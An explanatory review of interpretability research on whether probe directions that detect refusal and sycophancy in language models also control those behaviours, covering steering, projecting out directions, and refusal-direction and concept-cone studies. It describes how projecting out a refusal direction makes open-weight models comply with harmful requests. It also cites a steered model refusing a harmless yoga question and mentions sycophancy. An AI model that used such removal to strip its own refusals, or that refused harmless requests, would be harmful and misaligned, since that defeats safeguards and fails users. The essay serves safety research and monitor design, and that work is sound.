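# Whether Activation Probes That Detect Safety Concepts Also Show How to Control Them

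## How activation probes and interventions work

An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as whether a user's request to a chatbot is harmful, from the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output. Google DeepMind runs such probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Probes are appealing largely because they cost little to run. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the operator pays only for the probe, whereas having a second language model of similar size read every conversation could double the bill.

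A probe that detects when a model is treating a request as one to refuse may not show where refusal can be changed. Whether it does matters to developers, who want refusals to be reliable, and to anyone who wants the refusals to stop. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, describe the hidden premise behind much interpretability research (the study of what neural networks compute internally) as the idea that the direction that detects a behaviour is the same, or nearly the same, as the direction that controls it. This is a claim about how models work and could be false, but it is easy to assume because the same vector can be used for both detection and control.

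### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation and written h below.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the successive activations of a token form one running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token. Each layer then makes two additions to it. The first comes from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on the one token alone:

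h̃ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, a token's activation might enter a layer as (1, 0). If attention adds (0, 2) and the MLP adds (1, −1), it leaves as (2, 1). Real residual streams have hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

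Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no computation itself, and whatever one layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Someone with access to the model's activations can therefore read the stream at an intermediate layer and can also add to it.

### Why researchers look for directions

The architecture gives no reason to expect any single number in h, such as the 412th, to stand for anything. Rotating the whole stream, and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, would change the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour. So researchers look for directions. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the product vᵀh (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) is how far an activation extends along it. For v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

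The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent the features of their input as directions in activation space. In some early language models, for example, the embedding of "queen" lay close to the embedding of "king" plus a fixed vector for the change from male to female. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak form has plenty of support, but each result covers one feature, under a particular definition, in a particular model, layer and dataset, so a clean direction for sentiment in one model is rather limited evidence about refusal in another.

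Following earlier work by Park and colleagues, the survey also distinguishes the hypothesis that a linear probe can measure a concept from the hypothesis that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that the two are connected under a suitable inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. However, their analysis covers only the last layer, while Kramár and colleagues, for example, take their activations from the middle of the model.

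### Training and scoring a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to see what the intermediate layers of a network hold. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects requests with labels, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, runs the model on each, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Since a request has many tokens, the researcher either keeps the activation at the last token or averages over all of them. The probe itself is a weight vector w and an offset b, and its score is

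score = wᵀh + b.

The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The language model's weights do not change. With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and the activation (2, 1), the score is 1 and the probability is about 0.73. An operator using a threshold of 0.5 would flag that request.

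The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of new examples that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy can be misleading when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a probe that labels every request harmless is 99 per cent accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged as the threshold for flagging changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two harmful requests score 3 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

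Both measures compare the probe's scores with labels, and neither depends on what the later layers do with the activation. A probe could therefore reach an AUROC of 1 by relying on information that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### The mean difference, and why a probe can point elsewhere

There is a cruder way to get a direction, with no fitting at all. Average the activations on the harmful requests, average those on the harmless ones, and subtract:

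Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average over the class labelled 1, and μ₀ is the average over the class labelled 0. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) starts from this mean difference. A probe trained on the same examples often has a different direction, because it is trained to separate the classes, and cancelling noise helps separate them.

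*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that a classifier trained on brain recordings can give a large weight to a channel that contains none of the signal. For example, if one channel records a signal plus a heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and a second records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d, the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. Its weights are (1, −1), so the second channel counts as much as the first. These weights work well for reading the signal, but a surgeon who used them to decide where to cut could cut in the wrong place.

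In their second example, the two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so Δμ = (3, 0) and the classes differ only in the first number, x₁. Within each class, x₁ has variance 1.02, the second number, x₂, has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, so when one is high, the other tends to be low. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), about 63 degrees away from the mean difference. It puts the larger weight on x₂, even though x₂ alone doesn't help distinguish the classes. Scoring by x₁ alone puts the class means 3 apart, with a variance of 1.02 within each class. Scoring by x₁ + 2x₂ keeps the means 3 apart but reduces the variance to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42, so the classes overlap less.

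In general the best weights in this setting are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much the numbers vary, and vary together, inside each class. If the activations spread equally in all directions, Σ⁻¹ only rescales and the probe points along Δμ. Otherwise it tilts. For language models the formula needs a repair, because researchers usually have fewer examples than an activation has numbers, and Σ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to Σ before inverting it. A small λ gives a direction built for detection, and as λ grows the direction swings round to the mean difference.

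A probe trained by logistic regression tilts for a similar reason. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, non-perpendicular direction. Logistic regression then turns away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature, even when that feature is uncorrelated with truth in the data. How far a probe turns varies. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the two directions can nearly coincide when the classes separate cleanly and diverge when the classes overlap.

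The disagreement has a loose limit. The research group EleutherAI proves in *diff in means* that, with the usual kind of loss function, any linear predictor that beats the best constant guess has a weight vector with a positive inner product with Δμ, so the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Conversely, any vector within 90 degrees of Δμ beats a constant guess once its scores are suitably scaled and shifted. Knowing that a direction detects a concept better than chance therefore narrows down the direction very little, because half of all directions in activation space can do so, most of them very poorly.

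The mean difference, Δμ, does not necessarily control the model's behaviour. If the harmful requests in a dataset also happen to be shorter, or more often about chemistry, Δμ will reflect those differences as well as the harm.

### Steering and projecting out

To find out whether a direction does anything, researchers change activations while the model runs and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

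h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and a negative α reverses its direction. If h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3, then h′ = (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4), and the component along v rises from 2 to 5.

Projecting out removes that component altogether:

h′ = h − v(vᵀh)

With the same h and v, the component of h along v is 2, so projecting it out gives h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of v and h′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas projecting out shifts each one by the size of its component along v, so an activation with no such component does not change. Researchers call a direction sufficient for a behaviour if adding it causes the behaviour, and necessary if projecting it out removes the behaviour.

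Steering along a probe's own weight vector always raises the probe's score. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't guarantee any particular effect on behaviour. The additive form of the residual stream doesn't guarantee one either, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues. Later layers process the altered activations non-linearly, so their own contributions change too, and the final effect is generally not a simple function of the added vector. Whether steering works therefore has to be tested by experiment. Strong enough steering will also disturb a model's output in many ways, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions only at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

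Projecting out v can leave the concept readable to other linear probes. In the example, the altered activation (0.8, −0.6) has no component along v, but a probe with weights (1, 0) still gives it a score of 0.8. The theory of concept erasure deals with the stronger requirement that no linear probe can read the concept.

### What refusal training is for

After its first round of training, a language model can continue any text. Developers then train it further, or fine-tune it, to make it what Arditi and colleagues describe as both helpful and harmless, meaning that it should answer innocuous requests and decline harmful ones. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Because this training targets behaviour, a model that declines to explain something may still contain the explanation.

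Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with a cyberattack look very much like everyday questions from people who defend computer systems, so a model that refuses too readily fails many legitimate users. They also judge that current training methods do not make refusal robust enough to rely on alone, so they run probes as well. An activation monitor, a probe that an operator runs on live traffic, can flag a request whether or not the model refuses it.

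### Three kinds of access

Whether someone can probe a model or intervene on its activations depends on their level of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes these levels using a scale borrowed from software testing. With black-box access, a person sends in text and gets text back. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has this kind of access. They can try to talk the model out of a refusal, but they cannot train a probe on its activations or apply either formula to them.

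Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, which here means the ability to read activations. This is enough to train a probe, run a monitor and compute a mean difference, but not to steer the model, because steering requires changing activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool use but no access to model internals, and who therefore could not run a probe.

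Full white-box access means holding the model's weights and being able to read and change any part of it. Someone with this access can steer the model, project out directions, and fine-tune it further for purposes other than the developer's. Casper and colleagues also describe a slightly more limited form of access, in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. The auditor can still steer the model and project out directions, but the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw access. The developer cannot withdraw access to an open-weight model, because anyone may download its weights.

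## Predicting a behaviour, causing it and being needed for it

People who call something "the refusal direction" may mean that it predicts refusal, is enough to cause it, or is needed for it. A probe's score is evidence about only the first claim. Testing the other two requires interventions, and a direction can pass one of those tests and fail the other.

### A toy model with two coordinates

Suppose a model has two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, that are both 1 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one. A probe can label every request correctly by reading either number alone, and testing more requests of the same kind would never show which number the model uses. A researcher can learn more by changing *a* and leaving *b* alone, because the result depends on how the model turns the two numbers into a refusal.

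| The model refuses when | Harmless request, a raised to 1 | Harmful request, a lowered to 0 | So a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | still answers | still refuses | neither sufficient nor necessary |
| a = 1 or b = 1 | refuses | still refuses | sufficient, not necessary |
| a = 1 and b = 1 | still answers | answers | necessary, not sufficient |

With "or", b still causes refusals after a is removed. With "and", a cannot cause a refusal while b is 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the same two gates to explain why experiments that restore a behaviour and experiments that break it can find different parts of a network. It notes that both gates have counterparts in real transformers. An "and" can arise when one attention head (one of the units that make up an attention block) depends on the output of an earlier head, and an "or" when a spare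 head can take over another head's function.

In this toy model, the class averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the mean difference is Δμ = (1, 1). Adding it to a harmless request sets both numbers to 1 and produces a refusal under all three rules. Projecting it out of a harmful request sets both to 0 and stops the refusal under all three. The mean difference therefore predicts refusal perfectly, causes it and is needed for it, even under the rule where a does nothing. This shows that a direction can pass every test even when part of it has no effect.

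### Directions that predict without causing

Real models show something close to the table's first row. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B and ran the model on true-or-false statements under instructions to deceive. They broke the probe's direction into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 features made the top 100 on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features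 flipped 1 per cent.

Part of that gap comes from how the features were selected, since the probe-only group excludes the features the answer is most sensitive to. The gap also narrowed, to 12 versus 8.5 per cent, when Tiwari and colleagues selected the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half.

Removing a readable direction can also have the opposite of the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a point in a language model's training at which it does worse than chance on a task involving repeated names. A linear probe could read from the activations whether a name had appeared before. Subtracting that signal made the model do worse. Its score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one fell from −0.753 to −1.072 over four steps, falling at each one. Subtraction should have helped if the signal had been causing the errors.

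### What each kind of evidence supports

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to classify findings like these, with refusal as the worked example.

The lowest rung of the ladder of causation is association. If the chance of refusal given the activation h at a layer differs from the overall chance of refusal, then refusal is decodable at that layer. Even a perfectly accurate probe can establish only association, because an earlier layer may compute something that affects both h and the refusal. The middle rung is intervention. The researcher replaces h with another value h̃, lets the rest of the model run, and compares p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with p(refusal), where "do" marks a value that the researcher has imposed. A difference shows that changing the activation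 at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns whether the model would still have refused a particular request if its activation had lacked v.

Steering can show that a vector causes a behaviour, which is a weaker claim than showing that the model needs it. Joshi and colleagues argue that a vector which reliably shifts a model towards refusal is a "control handle", and that calling it the model's own refusal variable is a further claim. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and it may act through a shortcut that the model never uses without steering. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half were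 worded in a way that could suggest more than the method had established. The problem was verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which readers interpret differently, so the finding does not mean that half the results are wrong.

A researcher can run the same prompt through a language model twice, once normally and once with the probe direction v projected out, and see whether a particular refusal disappears. A doctor cannot make this comparison, because the same patient cannot be both treated and untreated on the same day. Putting necessity on the top rung of the causal ladder may therefore seem too strict for a language model, but the researcher still has to decide what to hold fixed. Removing v changes the input to the later layers, and the researcher has to say whether their response counts as part of the effect.

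*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives fairly clear evidence that a model can use an edited variable in its later computation, rather than merely being pushed towards an answer by the edit. Shih, Winnicki and Darve fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation so that it held the opposite bit and left the written text unchanged. On items where the edit should change the outcome, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, against about 2 per cent for edits of the same rank in random directions. When they changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match, which would not happen if the vector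 simply pushed the model towards one answer. This test would be hard to repeat for refusal, which has no comparable rule for what should come next.

### Detecting, steering and silencing the same direction

*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher on the forum LessWrong, reports all three tests on the same directions for refusal and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each model and behaviour, the researcher computed the mean difference and trained a probe by logistic regression. A direction passed the steering test if subtracting more of it steadily reduced the behaviour. It passed the test that the post calls silencing if projecting it out reduced the behaviour.

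The post treats steering as the test of sufficiency. But suppressing a behaviour by subtracting a direction does not show that adding the direction would cause the behaviour.

The silencing results were mixed. The last column of the table gives a measure of confounding, explained below.

| Model and behaviour | Projecting out the mean difference | Projecting out the logistic regression direction | Cosine after correction |
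|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | reduces refusal | reduces refusal | at least 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | raises refusal by 3 percentage points | reduces refusal | 0.54 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | reduces sycophancy | no effect | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | fails (AUROC 0.49) | fails at three of four checkpoints | 0.12 |

According to the post, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and every one could steer. The detection claim conflicts with the post's table, where the mean difference on Mistral has an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Because that direction didn't detect the behaviour, its failure is not a case of good detection and poor control. The table also covers only three model families, although the post refers to four.

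Two clear examples remain after these corrections: the mean difference for refusal in Gemma-2 and the logistic regression probe for sycophancy in Llama-3. The Mistral probe may be another, if its AUROC was as high as the post states. A researcher who checked only detection and steering would have seen nothing wrong in each case.

### Confounds within the classes

The author argues that the mean difference blends a direction the model uses with a confound, such as the length or formality of the prompt, that varies within each class and also differs between the classes. To test this, the author found the direction along which activations vary most within the classes, projected it out and recomputed the mean difference. The cosine in the table compares the original direction with the corrected one. A cosine of 1 means that they are the same, and a low one suggests that much of the original was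 confound. In Gemma-2, projecting out the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 percentage points, whereas projecting out the original raised it by 3.

The author argues that when a confound dominates the mean difference, projecting out that difference deletes the confound and leaves the useful direction mostly intact. This is true for some harmful requests but not for the average one. Suppose the first number in h drives refusal and the second records formality. Harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (3, 4), so the unit vector along the mean difference is v = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out v turns the harmful average into (0, 0), which removes its whole refusal signal. But a harmful request that is as formal as the average harmless one, (3, 0), becomes (1.92, −1.44) and keeps nearly two-thirds of its signal. An unusually informal one, (3, −4), becomes (3.84, −2.88), so its signal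 increases. Confounding can therefore explain why refusals persist, or even increase, if the requests in the silencing test don't share the confound of those used to compute the mean difference.

A confound can't explain the sycophancy result, because the cosine there was 1.00 and the correction found none. The probe that failed was the logistic regression probe, more likely because such probes tilt to cancel noise. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means were (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the best classifier pointed along (1, 2). Projecting out that direction moves the means to (1.2, −0.6) and (−1.2, 0.6), so four-fifths of the difference in the first coordinate remains available to later layers.

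The post ends with a procedure for operators of probes. They use the plain mean difference if the cosine is at least 0.80, and the corrected one otherwise. They then project the chosen direction out at every token, and treat it as an alarm if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in behaviour includes zero. The author reports that this procedure found all 17 working directions among 22 cases and raised the alarm on the other five. But the author picked 0.80 because it fell in a gap in the same data, between 0.55 and 0.92, and any value in that gap would have sorted the 22 cases identically. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the procedure would work on a new model. The author is least confident that the threshold would carry over to other behaviours. Because this is one person's work on two behaviours, the particular numbers deserve less weight than the demonstration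 that the three tests can disagree.

### Pushing a model outside its normal range

A steering result can mislead when the push is too large. Suppose the "and" model from the toy example works by refusing whenever a + b is greater than 1.5. On a harmless request with b = 0, raising a to 1 gives a total of 1, and the model answers. Raising a to 2 gives a total of 2, and the model refuses. The second result makes it look as if a alone is enough to cause refusal, but no request ever produces a = 2 without steering.

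Shih and colleagues measured the size of effective steering vectors for two tasks, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the activations with and without the task. At full length, they had 54 and 82 per cent of the effect of copying in the natural target activations at the steered layer and all later ones. When shortened to the length of the typical difference, they had less than 2 per cent. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, and they intervened at one token in one layer. Refusal steering usually acts on every token at lower strength, so these ratios may not carry over to it.

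A smaller push can also work through a path that natural inputs don't use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network with three hidden units, the third of which is inactive on every natural input. Its two class A inputs get positive scores and its two class B inputs get scores of zero. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one of the class B activations raises its score to 0.5, which counts as class A, and all of that increase comes from the third unit. For the other class B activation, the same vector works through an ordinary unit. The vector therefore changes the first activation's class through a path that no class A input uses, even though the experiment would seem to confirm that the vector encodes the class. They also found that common interventions on real models, including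 those with mean differences, move activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the part that has moved does not affect later layers.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described a related illusion in which a single direction combines two unrelated components. One differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output. The other can change the output but is normally the same for both prompts. For example, suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 0), and only the second number affects the output. Copying the component along (1, 1) from the first prompt into the second gives (0.5, 0.5). This changes the output because the second number is now 0.5, even though it was originally 0 for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues found such directions inside MLP layers and argue that directions in the residual stream, where safety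 probes usually read, are less prone to the problem.

A bigger effect isn't necessarily better evidence, either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares the effect of copying a learned direction from one prompt into another with the effect of copying the entire activation. In a small Qwen model reading film reviews, copying one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying everything. The paper also proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the entire activation has an effect of 1 and the learned direction has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of −2, which copying the direction alone leaves out. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to training that rewards larger effects. A mean difference involves no such training, but comparing it with a full copy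 would still be useful.

The strongest reply to these worries comes from research on how later layers process a disturbed activation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that activations from ordinary text sit in separate basins, regions towards which the layers pull nearby activations. Along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusals and another for compliant answers. When they moved the activation for the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations for later tokens were in that basin without further steering. A push of the right size can apparently put a model into a state much like one it reaches naturally. However, the evidence for refusal comes from a few illustrated prompts, and the large-scale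 measurements concern steering from English into Chinese.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. This is mostly because prompts are limited in number, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted point will almost never land exactly on another. The theorem is weaker evidence against steering than it seems, because it doesn't bound the distance to the nearest prompt's activation, and the model could still behave identically at two nearby activations. It does support the paper's narrower warning that success at steering a model with white-box access does not show that some prompt could achieve the same thing.

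### When later layers make up for a removal

While steering can make an unused direction look important, projecting out can make an important one look unused, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating such backups as "or" gates, and cite that paper for backups recovering about 70% of the original part's contribution. At that rate, removing a component that adds 10 points to an answer's score would lower the score by only about 3. The amount recovered varies too unpredictably to correct for. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, describe self-repair as imperfect and noisy, and found that it varied between attention heads.

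Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is not a backup switching on at all. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues turned down the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured what later parts of the model contributed. The contribution of a later part r followed a straight line,

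E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where λ is 1 in the untouched model, 0 when the signal has gone and −1 when it has reversed. If own_r = 1 and γ_r = −3, the part contributes −2 in the untouched model and +1 once the signal has gone. It looks as though it has come to the rescue, but its rule never changed. It was opposing the signal all along, and the opposition ended when the signal did. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights of this kind. The other 16 passed the signal on. Nobody should assume the same proportions for refusal, since Ahmad and colleagues had picked directions already associated with words for truth and falsity.

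A small drop after removing a direction means different things under the two accounts. It may mean that a backup provides a second source of the behaviour, or that a counterweight was always partly offsetting the direction's push, in which case the drop accurately measures the direction's net effect. Either way, *A necessity check for linear safety probes* concludes too quickly that a model wasn't using a direction if projecting it out changes nothing. In the "or" model, the rule reads *a* on every request, yet removing *a* makes no difference. The post does list self-repair among its limitations. A researcher can guard against one form of self-repair by projecting *v* out after every layer, so that no later layer can write it back, but the model may still reach the same refusal along a different direction.

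## Whether one direction controls refusal

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found, in each of 13 chat models, one direction that caused refusals when they added it and largely prevented them when they projected it out. Much of the belief that refusal has a single control comes from this work. The experiments tested whether one direction is enough to control refusal, but not whether it is the only such direction or whether any good detector of refusal will find it.

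### The original experiments

The 13 models had open weights, ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and came from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then used it to test both interventions on new requests.

In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the vector made the models refuse requests they would normally follow. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

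Projecting the direction out made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they had refused before. Since a model could stop apologising without giving a harmful answer, Arditi and colleagues scored each reply twice, once by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate classifier that judged whether the content was safe. Both scores fell. On these prompts, then, the direction was sufficient and largely necessary for refusal.

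The result is hard to dismiss as a side effect of adding too large a vector. The vector was the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations, so at the layer and token where the researchers measured it, adding it moved the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one: μ₀ + (μ₁ − μ₀) = μ₁. They also added it at every other token, where the change may be less natural. In a separate test on Qwen 1.8B, they left the activations unedited and instead added a string of text that stopped the model from refusing. The string reduced the component along the direction to about its level on harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. This is one string in one model, but it suggests that the component also rises and falls with refusal when nobody edits the activations.

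### A vector chosen for its effect

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed a mean difference at every layer and at each of several token positions after the request, so a model with 32 layers and five such positions would have 160 candidates. They tested each candidate on a separate set of prompts and kept the one that best removed refusal when projected out and best caused it when added, while changing little else.

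The final tests used fresh prompts, so luck in the selection can't explain the results. The chosen vector does control refusal on requests of this kind. But the final tests didn't cover the other 159 candidates, many of which may separate harmful from harmless requests just as well. So the study does not show that a direction that predicts refusal will also control it. If anything, the need for a selection step suggests that many such directions don't control refusal.

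*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) supports that suspicion. It repeats the search on newer models and finds that in many of them, especially Qwen 2.5, most of the mean differences have side effects too large to count as usable.

Arditi and colleagues describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find the direction, and they warn that their findings may not apply to larger or proprietary models. They also say that the direction's meaning is unclear. The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, but the vector could represent harm or danger instead. The yoga reply fits that reading, since the model invented a danger rather than simply declining. Later experiments also separated recognising harm from deciding to refuse.

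### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the refusal direction is unique. They searched for directions by their effect on the model's output instead of by averaging activations. Adding more of each direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and projecting it out had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

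They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets these conditions. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N. The region they consider, which they call a concept cone, contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them, and 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ is one of the directions in it. Negative coefficients are not allowed because subtracting a refusal direction makes refusal less likely, so b₁ − b₂ might have no effect at all.

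Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so they checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random and projecting out each in turn. The claim that every direction in a cone affects refusal therefore rests on samples, and it is weaker for cones with more dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, more of the sampled directions had little effect as the number of dimensions rose, and this began at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. The researchers suggest that a larger residual stream has more room for separate directions. The residual stream had 5,120 numbers per token in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

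A sceptic could reply that there is still one true refusal direction, v, and that the others work because they are close to it. Some geometry shows why this is unlikely. Suppose an activation is h = cv, and someone projects out a unit vector w at an angle θ to v. The component of h along w is c cos θ, so the component along v that remains is

vᵀ(cv − (c cos θ)w) = c(1 − cos²θ) = c sin²θ.

When w is 10 degrees away from v, projecting out w leaves about 3 per cent of the component along v, so it works almost as well as projecting out v itself. At 60 degrees, 75 per cent remains. The edges of a cone are perpendicular to one another, so they can't all be close to v. Even if v lay exactly in the middle of a five-dimensional cone, its cosine with each edge would be 1/√5, or about 0.45, and projecting out one edge would leave four-fifths of the component along v. If projecting out each edge on its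 own still removes refusal, either the edges themselves affect refusal or the later layers link them.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The later layers do link some of them. Perpendicular directions don't interfere with each other at the moment of the intervention. If rᵀv = 0, projecting out v leaves the component along r as it was:

rᵀ(h − v(vᵀh)) = rᵀh.

But projecting out v can also change what later layers add along r, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose the first number in an activation is its component along v, the second is its component along r, and the next layer copies the first number into the second. That layer turns (3, 0) into (3, 3). If someone projects out v first, the activation becomes (0, 0), and its component along r stays at 0 after the layer.

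Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that is perpendicular to the mean difference. When they projected out either direction, the activations in later layers pointed less strongly along the other. Finding two perpendicular refusal directions is therefore not enough to show that a model has two mechanisms.

They propose a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer under study, projecting out either one does not change the cosine between the activation and the other. Any influence that passes through the later layers would change one of these cosines.

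Several refusal directions met this condition, each independent of the mean difference and of the directions found before it. Projecting out any one of them reduced refusal clearly more than projecting out a random vector, although the effect shrank with each further direction. Removing several together from Gemma 2 2B had a larger effect than removing one. Combining mean differences from different layers did not increase the effect, as expected if they all captured the same thing. The researchers also showed that added text could weaken one of the independent directions, so the model can reach that region of activation space on its own.

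This evidence makes it hard to maintain that only one refusal direction exists, but it is less certain that there are several refusal *mechanisms*. The independence condition concerns whether two directions disturb each other, measured at the last token of a harmful request, so both could still feed the same later part of the model. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they found all their directions using the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding very different mechanisms.

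### Different vectors, one pathway

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) provides direct evidence that different refusal vectors act through the same later parts of the model. It compares three vectors for steering refusal at the same layer, one computed as the mean difference and two trained with different objectives. The cosines between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

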